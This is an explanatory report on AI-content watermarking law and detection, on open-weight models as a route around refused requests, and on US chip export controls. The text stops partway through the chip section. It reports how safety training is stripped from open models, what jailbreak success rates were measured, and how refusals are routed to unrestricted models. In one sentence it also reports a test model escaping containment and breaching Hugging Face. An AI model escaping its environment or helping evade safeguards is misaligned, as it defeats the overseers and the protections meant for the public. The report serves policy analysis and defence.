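Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Chance alone would produce about *γT* green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, so *z* is the number of standard deviations between the actual count and the count expected by chance. The detector reports a watermark if *z* exceeds a threshold its operator has chosen.

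Suppose a text has 200 tokens and each green list contains half of the vocabulary. About 100 tokens would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, *z* is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. People and unwatermarked models don't favour green tokens, so their text would have about 100 of them and a *z* near 0.

Under the normal curve, an unwatermarked text would score 4.2 or more about once in 90,000 times. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that real text departs slightly from the curve, which it attributes to correlations between a model's word choices and the green lists. With the same 200 tokens and half-vocabulary lists as in the example, *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found more false positives than the formula predicts. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays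 should expect slightly more than the one false accusation the formula predicts.

Short texts are much harder to judge. A 50-token passage with the same 65% share of green tokens scores only 2.1, which chance would produce about once in 60 passages. A 200-token text also scores about 2.1 if a person wrote half of it. The signal is also weaker where the model has little choice about the next word, as in a famous quotation or a line of code.

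### Marks and signed records for images

An image generator can hide a watermark in a finished picture. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, describe two ways to do this. The simpler way is to change pixel values directly. The other is to change a mathematical transform of the image, like those used for compression, which is more robust but takes more computing power. Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Developers of these models can also watermark a picture by putting a pattern in the starting noise.

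A *provenance record* is a note in a file's metadata about how the content was made or edited. The best-known standard, C2PA, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. C2PA adds a digital signature to the record, but the signature doesn't keep the record attached to the file. If a program drops the whole record, it leaves an ordinary file with no sign that anything is missing.

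Developers can combine these methods. A *fingerprint* is a code calculated from the picture itself, which a detector compares with a database of known pictures. If a file has lost its provenance record, a fingerprint or watermark can sometimes help recover it.

### What a missing mark means

Suppose, with invented figures, that generators mark 60% of AI-generated content and detectors recognise 90% of the marked content. The detectors find 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all AI-generated content and miss the other 46%. Most of that 46% never had a mark, so even a detector that recognised every mark would miss 40% of all AI-generated content.

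The absence of a detected mark is therefore only weak evidence that a picture is real. If half of the pictures in a news feed are AI-generated and the detector never flags a real one, a picture with no detected mark still has a 32% chance of being AI-generated (0.23 ÷ 0.73), down from 50% before the check.

Even this is too optimistic when someone is trying to deceive, because a forger can pick a generator that adds no mark. If all the fakes in the feed came from such generators, the detector would find no mark on any picture, and the chance would stay at 50%.

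### Which generators mark their output

Several of the largest developers now mark at least their images. Google uses its own watermark, SynthID, as well as C2PA records. It has also partnered with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI to promote trust across platforms, according to Massin (2026) in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Meta has said it adds an invisible watermark to its images, but for some time it gave outsiders no way to detect the watermark. The company has since launched a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI, according to Reinisch (2026) in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

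The European Commission (2026) lists all 103 organisations that had signed the marking section of an EU code of practice by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list, but all four marked their images when researchers checked in 2025, so the list is a poor guide to which companies mark their content.

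#### The 2025 audit

The best audit of adoption is still by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who tested 50 widely used image generators before any EU marking duty applied. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from an obvious deepfake prompt. They then read the metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and searched each product's documentation and code for mentions of marking.

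| Kind of generator | Number tested | Number with a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product | 10 | 8 |
| Product that uses another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| App that doesn't name its model | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The 38% includes five generators that marked only some of their images. Most of the marks were also fragile. Twelve generators used metadata, which is easy to lose, and six of those used nothing else. Eight had an invisible watermark, but only three of the eight put it in every image tested.

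Visible labels were rarer. The paper gives the share of generators using them as 8% in one place and 18% in another. According to its table of results, the 8% covers the four generators that always added a visible label, and the 18% also includes five that let the user decide or added one only in the free version.

The 38% may be too low, because the researchers could have missed watermarks that a company neither disclosed nor provided a detector for. Some products also had no download button, and saving the image another way may have removed its metadata. More importantly, the 38% is a share of products, and a few products make a very large share of all images. Most of the biggest ones marked their output, so the share of images with a mark was probably well above 38%.

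#### Checking claims about text

Outsiders find it harder to check whether a chatbot watermarks its text because they don't have the watermarking key. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) designed a test that doesn't need it. The tester writes a sentence and repeatedly asks the model to choose the next word from a fixed set. If the model's choices change with the preceding words in a pattern that randomly rearranging the results doesn't reproduce, the tester concludes that the model uses a watermark.

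*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which discusses an audit of a production model, explains how this result can mislead. A model may prefer certain words after certain others, and the test can't distinguish that preference from a watermark. The test can also miss a real watermark that is inactive at the point being tested. For text, the public therefore still depends largely on what developers say about their own models.

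### Why open software doesn't have to add a mark

Black Forest Labs and Stability AI both include an invisible watermark in the software for some of their image models. Yet Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't find it in many of the products built on those models. On Leonardo.Ai's website, where users can choose the model, images from the company's own model had no detectable mark, while some images from Black Forest Labs' models did.

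The watermark was missing because the software adds it in a separate step, after the model has made the picture. A company can make sure that this step always runs on its own servers, but people who download open software can remove the step or load the model into another program that never had it. A green-list watermark has the same limitation, because the bonus comes from the software that chooses each token, not from the model's parameters.

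A developer could instead train the model itself to produce marked output, whatever software runs it. Meta has worked with other researchers on watermarks built into image generation, which Rijsbosch and colleagues thought could be valuable for open models. A forger would then have to remove the mark, which takes more effort and skill than not adding one.

It is much less clear how long such a mark would last. Anyone with the parameters can train the model further, which may weaken the mark just as it can weaken a model's refusals. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works on video evidence, calls the doubts about feasibility real but solvable. It proposes that developers mark models during training, that people who retrain them preserve the mark where they can, and that hosting platforms preserve existing marks or add new ones to the models they distribute. The last two steps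 depend on cooperation, so they would do little to stop a determined forger.

Marking new models would also leave old ones unmarked. Two of the five most downloaded Hugging Face models that the auditors tested were versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and neither produced a detectable mark. Their developers can't add a mark to copies that people already have.

### Records that get lost

Provenance records often disappear without anyone intending to deceive. Social media platforms commonly strip metadata from shared pictures, partly to save bandwidth and partly to protect privacy, since metadata can reveal who took a picture and where. WITNESS wants records to list the tools and edits used but leave out personal details by default, which would give platforms less reason to delete the records.

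A picture may also pass through an editing program, an agency and a publisher's website before the public sees it, and any of them can overwrite or drop the record. Watermarks survive more of this handling, though cropping, resizing or converting a file can damage them. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes how three competent suppliers could all neglect the mark because each assumed that another was looking after it.

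Signed records can also help show that a photograph is real, if the camera signs each picture as it takes it. Older cameras generally don't, so their genuine photographs have no provenance record, just like an AI-generated picture that has lost its record on social media.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. It also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to tell people when they publish a deepfake, or AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Deployers don't have to disclose such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The fine for breaking either rule can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

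Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). This four-month transition is much shorter than the two years that Article 111 gives older general-purpose models. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the transition came from an amending law that the EU published on 24 July, nine days before the marking duty was due to apply to every system.

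The transition for systems has now ended, but older content remains permanently exempt. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, reports that deployers don't have to label deepfake images, audio or video created before 2 August 2026. For text, the cutoff applies to the date of publication. An unlabelled deepfake from July 2026 can therefore keep circulating without breaking this rule, although the Commission encourages organisations to label such material.

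#### The code of practice

The code of practice describes one way to comply with Article 50. Companies can choose another, but regulators have said they will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code requires at least two kinds of mark where no single mark is enough. For most files that means a signed provenance record and an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name a standard for the record, but IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news media, says only C2PA meets the criteria.

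Plain text can't contain metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and it is needed only for texts longer than 200 tokens. That threshold makes sense because a watermark's signal weakens quickly as passages get shorter. The Commission's guidelines also exempt translations, source code and short outputs from marking.

Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge, but they can restrict text detectors to verified experts because text detectors are less reliable. They must prohibit users from deliberately removing marks, and they may not promote tools designed to remove them. These rules don't bind someone who has never agreed to a signatory's terms.

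Fact-checkers currently have to try each provider's detector in turn. If one provider makes 20% of all AI-generated content and its detector recognises 90% of that, a fact-checker who uses only this detector misses 82% of all AI-generated content. The code requires signatories to make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. In the earlier example, where 60% of content had marks, a shared detector would cut the share missed to 46%.

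#### Open models under Article 50

The AI Act has no general exemption from marking for open-source software, but the duty applies only to complete AI systems. Reed Smith explains that the final guidelines put components, including models, outside Article 50. What the law requires therefore depends on how someone releases or uses an open model:

- A developer that publishes only the model's parameters has no duty to mark.
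- A company that builds a public image app on the model must mark the app's output.
- A person who runs the model at home for private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so the duty to label deepfakes doesn't apply either.

An early draft of the code would have narrowed this gap. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft suggested encoding marks in the parameters of open-weight models during training. WITNESS urged the drafters to keep the measure, arguing that without it, no later duty could close the gap and people spreading disinformation would face no obstacle. The final code softened the requirements for model-level marking. Model developers can still sign the code voluntarily, as Black Forest Labs has done.

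### California's law

The California AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. It requires *latent disclosures*, which are hidden marks, and *manifest disclosures*, which people can see or hear. Its rules for companies that run generators took effect on 2 August 2026, after lawmakers delayed them from 1 January. Later rules apply to companies that distribute content or make cameras, which Article 50 of the EU AI Act mostly does not cover.

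| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU marking for new systems and labelling of deepfakes; California's duties for generators |
| 2 December 2026 | EU marking for systems already on the market |
| 1 January 2027 | California's duties for large platforms and for sites that host AI systems |
| 2 February 2027 | Compatible watermark detection for signatories of the EU code |
| 1 January 2028 | California's duties for makers of new cameras and other recording devices |

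According to Orrick (2025), California counts social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines as large platforms if they had more than 2 million unique monthly users over the past year. These platforms will have to check the content they distribute for provenance data in widely used formats and tell users what they find. Under the EU's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, and the Commission merely encourages it to preserve and display marks.

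According to CalMatters's summary of the bill, camera makers must give users the option of a latent disclosure, but only on devices they first produce for sale in California from 2028. Older cameras are in effect permanently exempt. Owners won't have to replace working equipment, but for years many real photographs will have no signed record.

The law also deals with open models by regulating the websites that distribute them. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* describes the rule as a ban on hosting AI systems that don't comply, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Seers, a company that sells compliance software, says that from January 2027 these sites must ensure that downloadable systems can add both kinds of disclosure.

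This could cover open generators that Article 50 doesn't, and it puts the duty on a few large websites instead of many individual developers. But once a system is on someone's own computer, it doesn't have to add a mark, even if it can. The rule would also be hard to enforce against a website abroad.

### Whether partial marking helps

One argument for partial marking is that many people have no reason to hide that they used AI. If their tools add a mark by default, a social network can label their pictures automatically, and the label may stay with a joke or an illustration when strangers later share it as news. A detected mark is also strong evidence that content is AI-generated, although a missing mark is only weak evidence that it isn't. In the example with 60% marking, detectors would correctly identify more than half of all AI-generated content.

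Wider marking would also make deception less convenient. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most products that named an outside model used one from just a few developers. If those developers built robust watermarks into their models, people would have to make an effort to avoid a mark, whereas many now get unmarked images without trying. That might deter careless or impulsive forgers, though it would not deter a well-organised disinformation campaign.

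The case against labelling AI-generated content is that people may treat unmarked content as genuine. WITNESS warns that labelling some content while much of the rest has no label will distort how far audiences trust the unlabelled material. Misplaced trust would be most harmful with professional forgeries, since their makers are the most likely to use a generator that adds no mark. People could also wrongly dismiss a real photograph because it has no signed record.

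A label can also lead readers to doubt genuine content, because it shows only that AI was involved. DLA Piper points out that the code draws no precise line between ordinary retouching and AI manipulation. If a news agency uses AI to sharpen a genuine photograph and the software marks it as AI-manipulated, some readers may conclude that the event never happened.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses. Partial marking works reasonably well for labelling ordinary content in bulk, where missing some of it does limited harm, but it works badly as a test of whether one suspicious picture is real. Reporting the result accurately, as "no mark found from these generators", could reduce the false confidence, because a watermark detector cannot establish that content is "not AI-generated".

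## Open-weight models as a substitute for refused requests

People can run an image generator at home without its watermark, and a language model without most of its safeguards. Someone whose request Claude or ChatGPT refuses can therefore turn to an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI can't prevent this. Once copies of the model's trained parameters, or *weights*, have spread, the company that released them can't prevent it either.

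### Why hosted safeguards don't carry over

Classifiers, monitoring, bans and later fixes depend on the provider running the model on computers it controls. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights.

A model's training to refuse harmful requests is part of its weights, so it comes with the download, but people who have the weights can train it away, often cheaply. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 training a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters until it refused only about 1% of harmful requests. Most people don't have to do this themselves, because others share modified models on the same websites as the originals. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities and is harder with larger models, though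 researchers have partly succeeded with a trillion-parameter model.

Some open models have safeguards so weak that users have little or no need to remove them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with a 2025 NBC News test in which a jailbreak worked on OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models 97% of the time.

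A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a downloaded model has no rollback protection. OpenAI can end general access to GPT-4o whenever it chooses, but an open-weight model from the same year will work for as long as someone keeps the file.

Companies that host the largest open-weight models keep some control over their use. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most users need a company to host it. Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence that lets third parties run the model on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed. Hosting companies could monitor their customers, though a competitor could attract business by promising not to.

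### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, counting from when the best closed models reached the best open model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general capability between January and May 2026. On its scale, that was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's data to separately estimate the lag for hacking and security skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and separated public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

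| Measurement | Subject | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks probably measure ability on unfamiliar work better than public ones, because developers can prepare a model for a public test and the answers may end up in the model's training data. If so, open models may be further behind than most headline figures indicate.

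It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for open models released between January and September 2025, and its latest figure is shorter. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in its dated summaries, puts the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. The open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

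#### The gap once safeguards count

These comparisons mostly measure what a model can do without restrictions. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers switched off the American models' external safeguards. They then had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

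The two best closed models completed the whole attack in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts, while the open-weight Kimi K3 completed it in 1 out of 10. An attacker using a closed model also has to get past its safeguards. If those safeguards stop a share *s* of attempts, the better closed model succeeds with probability 0.7 × (1 − *s*), which falls below Kimi K3's 10% once *s* exceeds about 86%. If they stop 90% of attempts, for example, the closed model would succeed 7% of the time, and Kimi K3 would be the better choice for the attacker.

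These figures are only illustrative, because ten attempts per model are too few. But they show why an open model can matter to an attacker even when it is much less capable than the closed one. They also show the limits of improving the closed model's safeguards. Raising *s* from 90% to 99% would cut the attacker's chance of success on that model from 7% to 0.7%, but the attacker could still have a 10% chance with Kimi K3.

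By August, the difference on some tests had disappeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working exploits. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its scores, but a person choosing between the products would also face those safeguards when using Fable 5.

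### Models running on exposed computers

Nobody knows how many people run open models privately. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by researchers at the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys, covered only computers that could be detected from the internet and were running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, but many owners had changed that setting.

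Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. An outsider could have used fewer than that at any one time, since 36% appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 computers, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. About 5,000 were both capable and reliable, and available 87% of the time on average.

Anyone who finds an exposed computer may be able to use its model without an account, at the owner's expense. The researchers thought this would be most useful for bulk work such as spam and phishing messages. Just over 48% of the computers also offered *tool calling*, which lets a model run code or operate other software, so an intruder might be able to do more than generate text. A third or more of the computers were on home and telecom networks, depending on the classification used, and the researchers could not identify the network type for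 nearly a fifth. This makes it hard to find the owner and get an exposed model taken offline.

The study measured exposure, not misuse. At least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. The real number is higher, because the scans could read these instructions on only some machines. Most owners were probably careless rather than malicious. A careful attacker would keep a model off the public internet, so no scan could count it.

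The exposed models were also fairly weak. The most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is at least 200 times as large. But small models improve quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. For someone who insists on complete privacy at home, the lag is therefore closer to a year than to four months.

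### Evidence of switching

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published with its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI said that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

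The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but the case doesn't show that an open-weight model wrote the plan instead. According to the user's reports, colleagues had experimented with two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The user also described an organisation with hundreds of staff, who could have written the plan themselves. The campaign seems to have achieved little, and most of the posts that OpenAI found had almost no views.

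OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead because the user came back for editing help. Someone who had moved entirely to private models would have left no such evidence. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that fear of exposure had limited attackers' use of the best hosted models, and that GLM-5.2 removed this restraint. If he is right, some attackers will switch without ever being refused, and providers' refusal records will understate the problem.

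The clearest public example of someone switching models after a refusal involves a defender. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, the cloud model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help analyse the break-in, so the company's staff turned to GLM-5.2. Talos also claims that state-backed hackers moved to private models after providers banned them, but gives no source.

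#### What a counter-terrorism benchmark adds

A refusal protects less if another model gives a useful answer to the same question. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes a test of how 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, respond to requests connected with terrorism. Almost a third of nearly 2,500 responses gave a would-be attacker meaningful help beyond what a web search easily provides. The test used questions in English with no follow-up, so persistent users might get more help.

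Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, gave a partial ranking but no complete table of scores by model:

| Position | Models |
|---|---|
| Safest | Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi |
| Close behind | China's MiniMax |
| Lowest | Two Mistral models and two open models with their safety training removed |

The two models stripped of their refusals complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Openness did not determine how the other models ranked, and Falcon3, an open model, tied with Claude for the top position. But Falcon3's result applies only to the version its developer published. Other people can remove its refusals and share the modified model, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude's weights.

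The benchmark measures how easily someone could find a substitute, not how often people do. Tech Against Terrorism separately counts more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism or mass violence, involving at least 11 tools. These cases show that attackers use a range of products, but the announcement has no information on whether any of them changed tools after a refusal.

### The dispute over marginal risk

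If an open model will soon do what a closed one refuses, the closed model's safeguards may reduce marginal risk for only a few months, while they continue to inconvenience honest users. The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where the best open model is a close substitute and has weak safeguards.

#### What the delay is worth

Those months can still be valuable if defenders use them. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model at the time, only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became widely available. AISI also treats the gap as time to prepare. In a hypothetical case where defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a four-month head start would let them fix 34% of the original flaws, and a seven-month head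 start 52%.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users receive the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in Firefox's code but had not yet reached users. So the head start also has to cover the time it takes to distribute updates.

The value of delay depends on the subject. Once people install a software fix, the flaw is gone, so a delay of a few months can prevent some attacks for good. Defences against a new pathogen take much longer to build, so a short delay in access to dangerous biological knowledge mostly postpones the risk. A safeguard would have to last for years to make a similar difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions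 than the American models it was compared with.

The difficulty of switching to an open-weight model also deters some people. Running a large model privately takes money and technical skill, and a model with its safeguards removed may be less reliable than the original. An impulsive person may give up after a refusal, though a well-funded group won't. Hosting services and ready-made models without safeguards make switching easier, so the difficulty is likely to deter fewer people each year.

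#### Whether a dangerous open release has done much harm

In early October 2026, Lambert, a researcher and writer on open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos that April. He expected more cyberattacks, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a level similar to Mythos and that little seemed to have changed in the month or so since its release.

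Later that month, researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, and security teams struggled to keep up. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of turbulence. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploits, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

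Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures is enough to show how much harm open models caused. Victims often discover or report a break-in long after it happens, so a month is too short to judge. Defenders with closed models were also finding flaws in October, so the disclosures are weak evidence too.

#### What open models give defenders and others

According to AISI, organisations can run open models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. A hospital that can't accept Anthropic's storage rules, or a company whose product broke when OpenAI retired a model, may have good reason to want an open model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Governments can use open models to avoid depending on a foreign company that could cut off access.

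Talos calls the time security teams lose to refusals a "safety penalty". Analysts get refused because a request to explain malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from an analyst or an attacker. The refusal delays the analyst during an incident but doesn't stop the attacker, who picks a model that doesn't refuse. Talos considered this acceptable when closed models were far ahead, but thinks open models have since closed most of the gap.

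One of its suggestions is a gateway that detects a refusal and automatically sends the same request to an unrestricted model under the organisation's control. This fallback has the opposite purpose to Claude's, since the customer builds it to reach a model with fewer restrictions. It may be reasonable for a trained security team, but an intruder in the organisation's systems could use it too.

Talos is persuasive about the Hugging Face incident but gives no figures for how often refusals delay security teams. It also overstates the attackers' advantage by saying they face no penalty. Attackers face refusals and bans if they use hosted models, and avoiding those models means using a somewhat weaker one. Programmes that give verified defenders fewer restrictions, such as Anthropic's, could solve part of the problem if defenders can get approval before an emergency.

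The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes both sides of the argument about defence. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences. Large technology companies may therefore gain from capable open models while smaller organisations become less safe.

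### Safeguards that travel with the weights

#### Removing dangerous material from training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge, so a person can get at it by training away the refusals. Developers can instead keep that knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material.

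The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times what existing defences added after training could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. An attacker would also have to collect the missing material first, which takes some expertise.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best when the information is hard to find. The tested models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing information from related science.

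Later research is more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This did less damage to the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and filtering worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model did only as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

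Filtering is probably less suitable for hacking, which depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai further trained GLM-5.2 to improve its coding and its work as an agent, and the resulting model, GLM-5.3, also became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer could hardly filter out everything that contributes to this skill and still sell a good programming model.

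#### Training a model to resist changes

*Tamper-resistant training* is meant to make a finished model hard to alter. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published one such method and reported that it withstood thousands of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat it. In 2026, Kuo, Yadav and Smith again found that simple attacks defeat defences of this kind.

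These defences have to withstand more than those on a hosted model. Someone attacking Claude risks a ban with each attempt, and Anthropic can respond to the attacks it sees. With a downloaded model, an attacker can try as many methods as they like in private. The developer can't strengthen the copy they already have, so a tamper-resistant model has to withstand attacks invented after its release.

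#### Testing the worst case before release

If a model's safeguards might not last, its developer can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could browse the web, and in hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both subjects. The altered model might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but did not substantially advance them.

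This is a better basis for a decision than the refusal rate of the published version, since it assumes the refusals will fail. But OpenAI had to guess how well future attackers could retrain the model, and it can't take the weights back if it guessed too low. Comparing each new model with existing open models also allows risk to rise in small steps. If each of ten successive releases were only 5% more capable than the last, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the model people started with.

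Developers also don't have to act on test results. The British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and that it could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access. Moonshot still released the weights. The testers also found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models. It never produced the most serious type of exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

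#### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Until then, it can still fix problems, restrict access or cancel the release. In August 2026, for example, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing and gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, because it was concerned about the model's hacking skills.

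The weights were public by September, so the partners had only a few weeks to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models already get much more time than that, because open models lag behind closed ones. The delay also didn't produce strong safeguards, judging by how easily Fasano and colleagues got past them. A longer delay might have done more, but Z.ai competes with other open-weight developers, and customers may choose whichever model they can download first.

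Governments have so far left this decision largely to developers. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models with serious cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones. If that is right, the framework leaves out open models even though nobody can withdraw them after release, as a company can with a closed model.

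## Chips that fall outside US export controls

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but training or serving a large one takes hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted which of them China can buy. Because the rules have to define restricted chips by measurable properties, they leave a legal downgrade path. A company can design a chip that falls just under the limits and still does much of the same work.

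### What the controls aim at

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the aim as limiting China's military modernisation. BIS was concerned about AI models that could help design weapons, speed up military decisions or support cyberattacks. It also wanted to avoid unduly disrupting ordinary trade, so it restricted only the more powerful chips.

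A company needs a licence to export a restricted chip to China. Until 2026, BIS reviewed applications for the most powerful chips under a *presumption of denial*, meaning it normally refused them. The restrictions also apply to Chinese companies abroad, so a firm headquartered in Beijing can't avoid them by having the chips delivered to Malaysia.

### How a threshold defines a chip

The main measure since 2023 is *total processing performance* (TPP):

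TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

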